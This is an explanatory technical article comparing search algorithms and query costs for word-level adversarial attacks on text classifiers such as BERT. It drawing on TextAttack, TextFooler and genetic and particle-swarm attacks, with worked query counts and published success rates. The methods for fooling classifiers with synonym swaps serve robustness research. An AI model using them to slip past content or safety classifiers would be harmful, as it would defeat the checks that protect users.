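# Comparing search algorithms and query budgets for word-level text attacks

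## The attack as a search problem

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news story. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the classifier give the wrong label, although a human reader would still give the right one. A word-level text attack produces such inputs by replacing individual words with words of similar meaning. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and sometimes to generate extra training data for it. The classifier under attack is called the victim model.

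*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents an open-source library for running such attacks, gives a short example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used neural language model, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

Longer texts often need more changes. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a review that complained of terrible acting and a terrible plot. They changed five words, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%, even though "horrific" is, if anything, harsher than "terrible".

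An attacker cannot tell in advance that a classifier will treat the word "spotless" as criticism. The attacker has to send the changed text to the victim model and read the output, and each text sent is one query. Because each word has several possible replacements and any combination of words can be changed, the attacker needs a rule for deciding what to try next.

### The four parts of an attack

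TextAttack builds every attack from four parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search algorithm.

The goal function determines whether a changed text counts as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes.

The transformation takes a text and returns changed versions of it, such as every version made by replacing one word with a listed synonym. The constraints are yes-or-no tests that determine which of these versions are acceptable. A constraint may require the new text to stay close in meaning to the original, or allow no more than a fifth of the words to change. Most attacks also leave stop words such as "the" and "by" unchanged, and many forbid changing the same word twice.

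The search algorithm uses the results of earlier queries to decide which valid text to query next. Greedy search, beam search and genetic algorithms are common choices.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, has four components. Its goal is to make the victim model output any wrong label. Its transformation proposes up to 50 near-synonyms for a word, and its constraints check part of speech and sentence similarity. Its search algorithm ranks the words by their influence on the victim model's output and replaces them one at a time in that order. A researcher can replace this search algorithm with a genetic algorithm and leave the other components unchanged.

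Other papers divide the problem in much the same way. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts the four parts and treats each attack as a constrained search problem. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) divides the attack into two steps, reducing the search space and then searching what is left. The transformation and the constraints reduce the space.

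### The search space and its size

Let x be the original text and x′ a changed version. Write C₁ to Cₘ for the constraints, each of which is true or false for a given pair of texts. The definition that Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) use in *Searching for a Search Method* then amounts to

S(x) = { x′ : the transformation can produce x′ from x, and Cⱼ(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m }.

The definition of the search space S(x) does not depend on the search algorithm, so two algorithms can search the same space. An attack succeeds if it finds a member of S(x) that satisfies the goal function.

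How large is this set? Leave the constraints aside for a moment, and suppose the text has W words with T candidate replacements each. Every word then has T + 1 options, since it can also stay as it is. The choices are independent, so they multiply to (T + 1)^W. One of these combinations is the original text, which leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1

changed texts. For W = 20 and T = 5 this is 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take roughly 116,000 years. Twenty words is not a long text, either. It is the average length in MR, a collection of movie-review sentences that many of these studies use.

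Constraints shrink the search space, but not always enough to matter here. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a movie review, which would be four words in a 20-word text. With five substitutes for each word, there are 100 ways to change exactly one word, 4,750 ways to change two, 142,500 ways to change three and 3,028,125 ways to change four, or about 3.2 million texts in total. Tests of meaning and grammar rule out many of these, but the attacker has to run the tests to find out which. The tests run on the attacker's own tools, so they take computing time but use no queries.

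In practice, attacks query only a tiny part of the space. TextFooler, for example, averaged 166 queries per MR review against BERT. TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference* describes search methods as typically heuristic, meaning that they follow a sensible rule but aren't guaranteed to find the best answer. A failed attack can therefore mean either that no text in S(x) fools the victim or that the algorithm missed one that does. Exhaustive search would show which, but it is feasible only for very short inputs. "Perfect performance by the actor" has just 215 changed texts if "by" and "the" are off limits and each remaining word has five candidates.

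### What the attacker sees

Most of the attacks compared in this literature are black-box attacks. Alzantot and colleagues state the usual assumption that the attacker knows nothing of the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit inputs and read the predicted label and confidence scores. Attacks that use those scores are called score-based. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class, which makes the search much harder to guide.

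Scores help because they show progress before the label changes. The usual measure is

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where y is the true class and F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim model gives to that class. In the example of the terrible film, the score started at 0.22, since the model gave the true class 78%. It ended at about 0.60. An algorithm that compares two candidate replacements will normally keep the one with the higher score, even if neither has changed the label yet.

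With two classes, the label flips once the score passes 0.5. With three, it can flip at any score above 0.5 and must flip above two thirds, because another class is then more probable than the true one. Alzantot and colleagues report an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their attack changed "runner" to "racer", and the victim model's prediction changed from entailment to contradiction with only 43% confidence.

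The score is computed as if y were still the correct label for the changed text. If a replacement alters the meaning, a high score may simply reflect the classifier's correct response to the new meaning, and only the constraints guard against this.

### Candidate words and similarity checks

Three sources of candidate words recur in the comparisons.

An attack can find candidate replacements for a word by taking its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Ordinary methods give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, which puts antonyms such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) adjusted existing vectors to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. The adjustment removed "cheaper"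 and "inexpensive" from the nearest neighbours of "expensive" and kept "costly", "pricey" and "overpriced".

HowNet is a knowledge base that labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes, the smallest units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. WordNet is a hand-built database of English words that lists synonyms directly.

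The sources differ a good deal in how many substitutes they offer. On SST-2, a set of short review sentences, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 11.0 substitutes per word from HowNet and 3.1 from WordNet. Word vectors combined with a language-model filter gave 3.3, a figure that depends on where the attacker sets the cut-offs. Because the choices multiply across words, a 17-word text has about 1.7 × 10^10 changed versions with three candidates per word and about 2.2 × 10^18 with eleven. More candidates do not always mean better ones. For "pie", WordNet has no synonyms, while HowNet supplies about sixty words, including other foods such as "cheese", "popcorn" and "chocolate". Swapping one food for another may do no harm in a sentiment task, but it could easily change the right answer in an entailment task.

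Hence the similarity checks, of which four are common:

- Word-vector cosine compares the old word with the new one by the angle between their vectors, with 1 meaning the same direction.
- BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compares two sentences token by token, using vectors that depend on the surrounding context.
- The Universal Sentence Encoder, from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), turns each whole sentence into a single vector, so that one comparison covers the full text.
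- A part-of-speech check requires that, say, a noun replace a noun.

Yoo and colleagues combined the sources and the checks into three search spaces, with a minimum of 0.9 for every similarity measure.

| Candidate source | Checks |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | Word-vector cosine, BERTScore, part of speech |
| HowNet | BERTScore, part of speech |
| WordNet | Universal Sentence Encoder, part of speech |

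They left out the word-vector check for HowNet and WordNet because some of the substitutes might have no vector to compare.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the thresholds. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that TextFooler's original settings allowed some strange substitutions. In one review, a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". They asked human judges which thresholds preserved meaning, then raised the minimum word-vector cosine to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker, without changing the search process. The attack success rate against BERT on MR fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing only the word-vector threshold raised it to 52.9%. Some attacks still succeeded under the strict rules, including one that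 only changed "film" to "films".

### Measuring success and cost

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a valid text that changes the victim's answer. Studies normally count only inputs that the victim originally classified correctly. Some papers instead report the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, in which case the success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, which gives a success rate of 74.5/86.0, or 86.6%.

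An attack's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it sends to the victim model. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a stand-in for running time. The number also matters to an attacker who pays for each query or who might attract attention by sending too many. Longer inputs take more queries. TextFooler's average against BERT rose from 166 queries on MR to 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. An average can include or leave out failed attacks, and the choice can change how many queries an algorithm appears to need.

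The perturbation rate is the percentage of words changed in a successful attack. It was 20% for the "Spotless" example, where one word in five changed, and TextFooler averaged 16.7% against BERT on MR. A low rate is a rough sign of quality, though one badly chosen word can change the meaning more than three good synonyms. Some studies also use the rate as a constraint. Zang and colleagues discarded any adversarial example with more than 25% of its words changed.

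All of this makes published success rates hard to compare. The TextAttack documentation advises against comparing ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate could come from a better search, a better transformation or looser constraints. The drop from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, with the same search algorithm, shows how much the constraints alone can contribute. To compare the algorithms themselves, one has to hold S(x) fixed, vary only the algorithm, and measure how much the success rate changes and how many queries any improvement requires.

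## How the search algorithms work and how many queries they use

Comparisons of word-level attacks often include five families of search algorithm: greedy search, beam search, greedy search with word importance ranking, genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization. All can use the score to guide the search, but they differ in how many changed texts the attacker keeps from one round to the next and how many candidates the attacker queries before choosing one.

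We can count the queries for a text that again has W = 20 and T = 5, where three replacements are enough to change the label. We assume that every candidate passes the constraints, that the attacker does not reuse stored results, and that the attacker already has the original text's score. We also assume that no word changes more than once, a rule that Yoo and colleagues applied to every algorithm they tested.

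### Greedy search

Greedy search keeps a single text, starting with the original. In each round, the attacker replaces each unchanged word with each of its candidates, one substitution at a time, and queries all the resulting texts. The highest-scoring text becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops when that text changes the label or when no valid replacements remain.

In the example, the first round takes 20 × 5 = 100 queries. One word can then no longer be changed, so the second round takes 19 × 5 = 95 and the third takes 90, for a total of 285. The last round counts in full because TextAttack's code queries all of a round's candidates before checking whether the best one succeeded.

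In general, round r takes (W − r + 1) × T queries, and k rounds take

T × (kW − k(k − 1)/2).

If the attacker has to replace every word, k = W and the total is T × W(W + 1)/2, or 1,050 in the example. The squared term dominates for long texts, so Yoo and colleagues give the growth as W²·T, which leaves out constant factors such as the one half.

One factor of W comes from the number of words the attacker examines in each round, and the other comes from the number of rounds, which grows with W only if longer texts need more replacements. Doubling the example to 40 words raises the number of queries from 285 to 585 if three replacements are still enough, but to 1,125 if the attacker needs six.

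Greedy search moves to the best new text even if it scores lower than the current text. This lets the search continue past a round in which no replacement helps, but the final text may then contain a change that contributed nothing.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps the b highest-scoring texts instead of one, where b is the beam width. In each round, the attacker queries every single-word replacement of every text in the beam, pools the results, and keeps the top b. The stopping rule is the same as for greedy search. Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1, and TextAttack implements it that way. TextAttack's default width for beam search is 8.

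The first round starts from only the original text, so it takes 100 queries at any beam width. With a width of 4, the second round takes up to 4 × 19 × 5 = 380 queries and the third up to 4 × 18 × 5 = 360, so the three rounds take at most 840. A width of 8 raises the maximum to 1,580. Every round after the first uses up to b times as many queries as in greedy search, so the total grows as b·W²·T.

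The number of different texts is slightly smaller, because replacing word 3 and then word 7 gives the same text as replacing them in the opposite order. If the four texts in the beam each have a different word changed, six of the 380 second-round candidates are repeats. TextAttack can store up to 2^20 (about a million) results so that the victim model does not have to process the same text twice.

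These repeats can also narrow the beam. TextAttack collects the candidates in a list without removing duplicates, so one text can take up two of the four places. This is quite likely in the second round, since the two best single replacements often make a good pair. The pseudocode published by Yoo and colleagues uses a set instead, which holds each text only once.

With a wider beam, a text in second or third place after one round can still lead to the best text of the next. But a wider beam isn't guaranteed to do better than greedy search, because four other texts can push out the one that greedy search would have followed, even if that text was one replacement away from success.

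### Greedy search with word importance ranking

Greedy search and beam search re-examine every unchanged word in each round. Word importance ranking avoids this by fixing the order of the words at the start. The attacker goes down this list, queries the model with each word's T candidates, and keeps the best one. Between steps, the attacker stores one text and the list. The search stops when the label changes or the list ends.

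Ranking the 20 words by deletion takes 20 queries, one for each word. If the top three words are the right ones, replacing them takes another 3 × 5 = 15 queries, for a total of 35, about an eighth as many as greedy search uses. Going through the whole list would take W + W × T = 120 queries, so the number of queries grows as W·T.

Yoo and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the words. The totals below assume that the three words the attacker needs come first in the list.

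| Ordering | Basis for the order | Queries before any replacement | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK | Score after replacing the word with an unknown token | 20 | 35 |
| DEL | Score after deleting the word | 20 | 35 |
| PWWS | The UNK measurement combined with the effect of the word's best candidate | 120 | 135 |
| Gradient | Size of the loss gradient at the word | 0 | 15 |
| Random | Chance | 0 | 15 |

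#### Unknown token and deletion

UNK replaces a word with the unknown token, the placeholder that a language model uses for words outside its vocabulary, and DEL deletes the word. Both measure how much the victim model's output depends on the word. The attacker cannot use the resulting texts as adversarial examples, even if one changes the label, because a text with a missing word is outside the search space.

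TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers F_y, the true class's probability. If the deletion also changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new class's probability. With two classes, a deletion that lowers F_y from 0.90 to 0.55 scores 0.35, while one that lowers it to 0.40 changes the label and scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. TextFooler removes stop words only after scoring them, so it uses some queries on words that it will never replace.

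#### PWWS

A word can matter a great deal to the victim model and still have no useful synonym. UNK and DEL would put such a word near the top of the list, because they measure only the effect of losing it. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, proposed an ordering, PWWS for short, that also takes account of the available replacements. It has three steps:

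1. Replace each word in the original text with an unknown token and record the drop in the true class's probability. This is the word's saliency, S_i.
2. Query every candidate for each word, still in the original text, and record the largest drop that any of them causes. This is ΔP_i.
3. Rank the words by softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i is e^(S_i) divided by the sum of the same expression over all words.

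Suppose word A has a saliency of 0.40, but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.10. Word B has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that lowers the probability by 0.30. UNK puts A first. PWWS puts B first because, without the common divisor, A's value is e^0.40 × 0.10 = 0.15 and B's is e^0.10 × 0.30 = 0.33. The synonym's effect usually influences the order more than saliency does. A difference of 0.30 in saliency multiplies a word's value by only 1.35, whereas the better synonym here multiplies it by three.

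TextAttack's code multiplies by the score after the replacement rather than the change in score. The two are almost the same if the victim model starts out nearly certain of the true class, because the original score is then close to zero.

The first step takes W queries and the second takes W × T, so the attacker uses 120 queries before replacing anything. In Ren and colleagues' version, the attacker keeps the synonym that did best in the second step, so each replacement needs only one more query, to check whether the label has changed. Three replacements bring the total to 123. In the version that Yoo and colleagues describe, the attacker queries all five candidates again when it reaches each word, so three replacements bring the total to 135. The extra queries let the attacker account for the replacements already in the text when choosing each synonym.

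The number of queries PWWS uses still grows as W·T, but it uses so many before the first replacement that it is a poor choice when few replacements are needed. If one replacement is enough, greedy search takes 100 queries and the 135-query version of PWWS takes 125. With two replacements, greedy search takes 195 and PWWS takes 130. Other attacks use fewer queries to estimate which words matter.

#### Gradient and random order

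For the gradient ordering, Yoo and colleagues rank words by the size of the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The gradient with respect to a word's vector measures how quickly the loss would change if the vector moved slightly. When the model splits a word into several pieces, they average over the pieces. The ranking needs no queries in the usual sense, but the attacker must be able to compute gradients through the victim model, so TextAttack labels this ordering as not black-box. The ranking is also approximate, because replacing a word moves its vector much further than the slight change the gradient describes.

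Random order needs no preparation and is a baseline for checking whether the other rankings are worth the queries they use. If changing any three words is enough, random order takes 15 queries and deletion ranking takes 35. If three particular words have to change, the last of them comes on average at position 3 × 21/4 = 15.75 in a random order of 20 words, so the attacker would need about 79 queries and might make a dozen unnecessary replacements. In the example, deletion ranking uses 20 queries at the start and saves five for every unhelpful word the attacker no longer has to try, so it uses fewer queries than random order if it spares the attacker more than four such words.

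For very long inputs, TextAttack has an option to rank and search only the first N words. With N = 100, a deletion ranking takes 100 queries on an 885-word news article instead of 885. The attack then does not change the other 785 words, even if they determine the label.

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of solutions and combines the better ones to make new ones. In the version by Alzantot and colleagues, the population is p = 60 changed copies of the original text. The attack depends on a subroutine called Perturb, which changes one word as follows:

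1. Choose a word at random, giving more weight to words with many near neighbours among the word vectors.
2. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours and discard any that are too far away.
3. Use a separate language model to pick the four that best fit the surrounding words.
4. Query the victim model with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

Only the last step uses queries, so T is 4 with these settings. The TextAttack version of the attack, whose settings Morris and colleagues list in full, also cuts eight candidates to four.

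The attacker calls Perturb 60 times on the original text to create the first population. If the highest-scoring text has the target label, the attack stops. Otherwise that text goes into the next generation unchanged, and the attacker fills the other 59 places with children. Each child has two parents, drawn at random with probability proportional to score, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability (crossover). Perturb then changes one word in each child. The attack fails if it does not find a successful text within g = 20 generations, or if the text it finds has too many changed words.

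Perturb returns the same replacement whenever it picks the same word of the same text. The first population for a 20-word input can therefore contain at most 20 different texts, even though it has 60 places. Crossover creates most of the variety later on.

Each child needs queries for only one word, so a generation takes at most p × T queries, and g generations take at most g·p·T. In the example, p × T is 60 × 5 = 300, but the exact maximum is 59 × 5 = 295 because the attacker has already scored one of the 60 texts. A text with three replacements can appear in the first generation of children if crossover combines a change from each parent and Perturb adds another. Including the 300 queries for the first population, the attack would by then have used up to 595, about twice as many as greedy search. A full run of 20 generations takes about 6,000 queries.

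These limits apply to the procedure that Alzantot and colleagues describe, but the code in TextAttack can use more queries. If none of a word's candidates raises the score, the code tries another word, and it may go through most of the text before it finds a candidate that does. It also queries each child once after crossover, before changing any word.

The formula g·p·T does not contain W, so each generation uses the same number of queries for a long review as for a single sentence. The long review may need more generations, however.

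### Particle swarm optimization

Particle swarm optimization also works with a population, but each member moves towards good solutions instead of producing children. Zang and colleagues adapted it from a method for continuous spaces that was inspired by flocking birds. Each of the 60 members, or particles, is a changed text. Each word in the text has a velocity, a number that controls how likely the word is to change in a move. Between rounds, the attacker keeps the texts, the velocities, the best text each particle has reached, and the best text any particle has reached.

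Each particle starts as the original text with one word replaced, and its velocities are random. A round then has four parts.

First, the attacker scores the particles and updates the record of best texts. If any particle has the target label, the attack stops.

Next comes the velocity update. For each word the new velocity is

v ← ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(own best, current) + I(overall best, current)],

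where I compares the words that two texts have at the same position. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, so the earlier velocity matters less and less. Zang and colleagues print I as +1 where the words match and −1 where they differ. Taken literally, this would make a particle less likely to copy a word from a better text when its own word is different. The code in TextAttack uses the opposite sign, with a positive value where the words differ, which does pull the particle towards the better text.

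The particle then has two chances to move, first towards its own best text and then towards the overall best. During the run, the probability of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the probability of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore tend to search around their own best texts early on and gather around the overall best one later. In each move, each word is copied from the better text with probability sigmoid(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the word's velocity. TextAttack limits velocities to between −3 and 3, so this probability stays between 0.047 and 0.953.

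Finally, mutation may replace one more word. The probability of mutation is 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words that differ from the original. This probability is zero once half the words have changed. A 20-word text with three changes has a 70% chance of mutating.

Mutation uses most of the queries. Before changing a word, the TextAttack code queries every candidate at every position, which takes up to W × T = 100 queries for one particle. It finds the best candidate for each word, then chooses one of these at random, favoring larger improvements. For 60 particles, this takes up to p × W × T = 6,000 queries per generation, so g generations take up to g·p·W·T queries, or 120,000 for 20 full generations. This maximum is W times the genetic algorithm's, because the genetic algorithm examines the candidates for one word per child rather than for all 20.

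The number of queries is usually well below this limit. All particles start from the same original text, so one set of 100 queries is enough to create the whole swarm. Later, some particles skip mutation, and every particle has some words that are already off limits. If all 60 texts had three changed words, a generation of mutations would take about 60 × 0.7 × 85 = 3,570 queries on average, plus about one query per particle to score the texts after they move. Stored results reduce the number further when several particles hold the same text.

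TextAttack also includes a later variant called LEAP, in which mutation always takes the best replacement instead of drawing one at random. This makes the search greedier, but the attacker still has to query the candidates at every position to find the best one.

### How the costs grow with the text

The example favours algorithms that do well on short texts. The table below adds a text ten times as long. It has 200 words, 30 of which must be replaced, so the share of changed words stays at 15%. Each word still has five candidate replacements.

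| Algorithm | Growth | 20 words, 3 replacements | 200 words, 30 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | W·T | 35 | 350 |
| Greedy search | W²·T | 285 | 27,825 |
| Beam search, width 4 | b·W²·T | up to 840 | up to 108,300 |
| Genetic algorithm, population 60 | g·p·T | up to 300 per generation | up to 300 per generation |
| Particle swarm, population 60 | g·p·W·T | up to 6,000 per generation | up to 60,000 per generation |

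Deletion ranking uses ten times as many queries on the long text as on the single sentence, and greedy search uses nearly a hundred times as many. An attacker might well accept greedy search's 285 queries on the sentence, instead of deletion ranking's 35, if the success rate were higher, but the same choice on the long text means 27,825 queries instead of 350.

The genetic algorithm uses about 6,000 queries for 20 generations at either length. A child has on average as many changed words as its parents, plus the one that Perturb adds. Ignoring the effect of selecting better parents, a text would therefore have about 21 changed words after 20 generations, short of the 30 it needs. Selection can speed this up, because texts with more useful changes tend to have higher scores and so become parents more often. An attacker who wants to be sure of reaching 30 changes would still have to allow more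 generations, which would use more queries.

None of these formulas predicts how often an algorithm succeeds. Greedy search, beam search and the non-random rankings always give the same result for the same input and victim model, while the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Yoo and colleagues measured success rates and query counts together.

### Which mistakes an attacker can correct

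An early replacement that seems useful on its own can turn out to be useless, or even harmful to the attack, once other words have changed. Greedy search cannot undo the replacement, because it never changes the same word twice. But it re-evaluates all the remaining words after every replacement, so each new choice is based on the text as it now stands.

Beam search can drop a text that contains a bad replacement, as long as a text without that replacement scores well enough to stay in the beam. Once all b texts in the beam share the replacement, the search cannot undo it.

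Importance ranking gives the attacker the least room to correct earlier choices. The attacker ranks the words using the original text, visits each word only once, and keeps the same order even if the first replacement makes another word far more important. In the original form of PWWS, the attacker also chooses all the synonyms before making the first replacement and cannot change them later.

The two population methods can restore original words. In the genetic algorithm, if only one parent has "horrific" in place of "terrible", a child may inherit "terrible" from the other. A particle can likewise copy an original word from a better text. In the TextAttack code for both methods, a restored word counts as unchanged and can be replaced with a different word. But crossover cannot remove a replacement that every text in the population shares, and a particle cannot drop one that is also in both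 of the texts it moves towards. TextAttack's improved genetic algorithm can replace the same word up to five times, so it can still change a replacement that every text shares. Local search can put original words back directly.

A search that follows a fixed word order can miss two replacements that change the label only when combined. Suppose there are two classes and the victim model gives the true class a probability of 0.90. Replacing word A alone raises this to 0.92, replacing word B alone lowers it to 0.70, and replacing both lowers it to 0.40, which changes the label. TextFooler accepts a replacement only if it changes the label or lowers the true class's probability. If A comes first in the ranking, TextFooler tries it, rejects it, and moves on to B. It accepts B but never goes back to A, so it never queries the pair. Greedy search picks B in the first round, then tries A again with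 B in place and changes the label.

A pair is harder to find when neither replacement helps alone. Suppose replacing B alone gives 0.91 instead of 0.70. TextFooler now rejects both replacements and misses the pair in either order. Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for importance ranking has no such acceptance test, so it keeps the best candidate for A even though the score falls. It can then find the pair when it reaches B, provided the right candidate for A was also the best of the five when tested alone.

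Greedy search can also miss this pair for a long time, since it will choose any other replacement that leaves the probability at 0.90 or below before it tries A or B. Beam search finds the pair in the second round if either A or B entered the beam in the first. Crossover could combine A and B by chance, but the genetic algorithm in TextAttack keeps only replacements that raise the score, so neither is likely to enter the population alone. Similarly, the mutation step in TextAttack's particle swarm never selects A or B while any other replacement raises the score. An attacker could be certain of finding the pair by querying every combination of two replacements, but the 20-word example has 4,750 of them.

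## Early comparisons that changed the search space along with the algorithm

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers usually published a new search algorithm as part of a complete attack, with its own candidate words and constraints, and compared that attack with earlier ones. If the new attack succeeded more often, the cause could have been a better search algorithm, a larger search space, or both.

Comparisons that change the search space along with the algorithm can be misleading. In a made-up example, 40 of 100 inputs have at least one valid text that fools the victim model under strict constraints, and 90 have one under loose constraints. Algorithm A finds such a text in 80% of the cases where one exists, and algorithm B in 90%.

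| Successes out of 100 | Strict constraints | Loose constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 32 | 72 |
| Algorithm B | 36 | 81 |

B is better in both columns. But if A's inventor tests it under loose constraints and compares it with B's published result under strict ones, A seems twice as successful, with 72 successes against 36. The difference of 36 combines a gain of 40 from loosening A's constraints with a loss of 4 from using A instead of B under strict constraints. Readers can't separate these two effects if they see only the 72 and the 36.

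### TextFooler and the genetic attack

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack on IMDB, which contains full-length movie reviews, and SNLI, which contains short sentence pairs for textual entailment. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of inputs and the genetic attack on 97.0%. On SNLI the gap was much larger, 95.8% against 70.0%. The genetic attack's figures match those Alzantot and colleagues published, so Jin and colleagues apparently reused them instead of rerunning the attack.

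The two attacks followed different rules.

| | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 8, cut to 4 | Up to 50 |
| Minimum word-vector cosine | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Check on the whole text or context | Language model | Universal Sentence Encoder |
| Limit on words changed | 20% on IMDB, 25% on SNLI | None |
| Goal on SNLI | Turn entailment into contradiction, or the reverse | Any wrong label |

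The cosine thresholds are those that Morris and colleagues give. Jin and colleagues state 0.7 for TextFooler, which is still looser than 0.75.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language model removes an average of 65% of candidates.

If every word loses 65% of its candidates, the number of texts with exactly four changed words falls by 98.5%, since 0.35^4 is about 0.015.

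When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-encoder constraint, the attack's success rate against BERT rose from 86.6% to 92.8% on MR and from 85.0% to 87.7% on IMDB. The average number of queries on MR fell from 166 to 131, so looser constraints can make the same algorithm look more efficient as well as more successful.

On SNLI, the limit on changed words and the narrower goal probably also lowered the genetic attack's success rate. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, so a 25% limit allows two replacements. A "neutral" answer from the victim model counted as a failure for their attack but a success for TextFooler. Their victim model added up the word vectors in each sentence, while TextFooler attacked InferSent, which uses a recurrent network.

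Jin and colleagues also report that TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words on IMDB, against 14.7% for the genetic attack. But Alzantot and colleagues limited the reviews to 100 words, while TextFooler's averaged 215. TextFooler therefore changed roughly 11 words per review and the genetic attack at most 15, so the attacks differed much less in the number of words changed than in the percentage.

### The Metropolis-Hastings attack

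Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, built an attack on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw random samples from a complicated probability distribution. The attack goes through the text word by word and proposes a replacement, insertion or deletion at each position. The distribution it samples from is

π(x) ∝ LM(x) × C(ỹ | x),

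where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives to the text x, and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the victim model gives to a wrong label ỹ. The attack moves from x to a proposed text x′ with probability

min{1, π(x′)g(x | x′) / (π(x)g(x′ | x))},

where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise it keeps x. The search therefore favours texts that are fluent and push the victim model towards the wrong label, but neither factor in π measures whether x′ still means the same as the original.

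With at most 6,000 queries per input, the black-box version of the new attack and the genetic attack both succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews. The black-box version used an average of 1,372 queries, and the genetic attack used 1,428. On SNLI, the black-box version succeeded on 86.6% of inputs with an average of 682 queries, while the genetic attack succeeded on 76.8% with 972. A second version of the new attack, which also used the victim model's gradients, succeeded on 99.9% of IMDB reviews and 88.6% of SNLI inputs with even fewer queries.

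Yoo and colleagues object that this comparison left out the constraints that the genetic attack uses to preserve meaning. The objection applies fully to SNLI. On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues forbade changes to sentiment words such as "great" and negations such as "not", and the black-box version only tied with the genetic attack on success rate. It led by ten points on SNLI, which had no such rule, but the two datasets also differ in text length and task.

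In one of the SNLI examples, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second says that "a male has a device near his mouth". The attack changed "male" to "man" and "mouth" to "car", and the victim model's answer changed from entailment to neutral. Neutral is the right answer for the new sentence, because the first one mentions no car, but the attack still counted as a success.

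Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such replacements change the meaning and suggest limiting the distance between word vectors. They also asked volunteers to label 40 adversarial IMDB reviews from each attack, and 99.2% of those from the black-box version kept their original label. But for SNLI, the volunteers only ranked the sentences by fluency. Yoo and colleagues left the attack out of their benchmark because they could not replicate its results.

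### How much the constraints change the success rate

To measure the effect of the constraints directly, Morris and colleagues first collected ten judgements on each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. Judges rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). The genetic attack scored lower despite its stricter word-vector threshold, perhaps because it had no sentence encoder, so a set of constraints can be stricter than another in one respect and looser in a different one.

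They then ran TextFooler on several datasets under its original settings, under their stricter constraints, and with each stricter constraint removed in turn. The figures are success rates against BERT, in percent. Yelp is a dataset of business reviews.

| Constraints | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original settings | 86.6 | 85.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| All strict constraints | 10.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
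| Strict, without the grammar checker | 11.6 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Strict, without the sentence check | 28.7 | 45.0 | 22.9 | 31.2 |
| Strict, without the word-vector check | 52.9 | 87.1 | 74.6 | 69.8 |

The strict constraints lowered the success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. On IMDB, removing the word-vector check raised the rate above its original level, with the other two checks still in place.

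In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues ran both search algorithms under both sets of constraints, attacking BERT on 1,000 MR samples.

| Search algorithm | Strict constraints | TextFooler's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's importance ranking | 10.6%, 27 queries | 91.1%, 77 queries |
| Genetic algorithm | 12.0%, 4,432 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |

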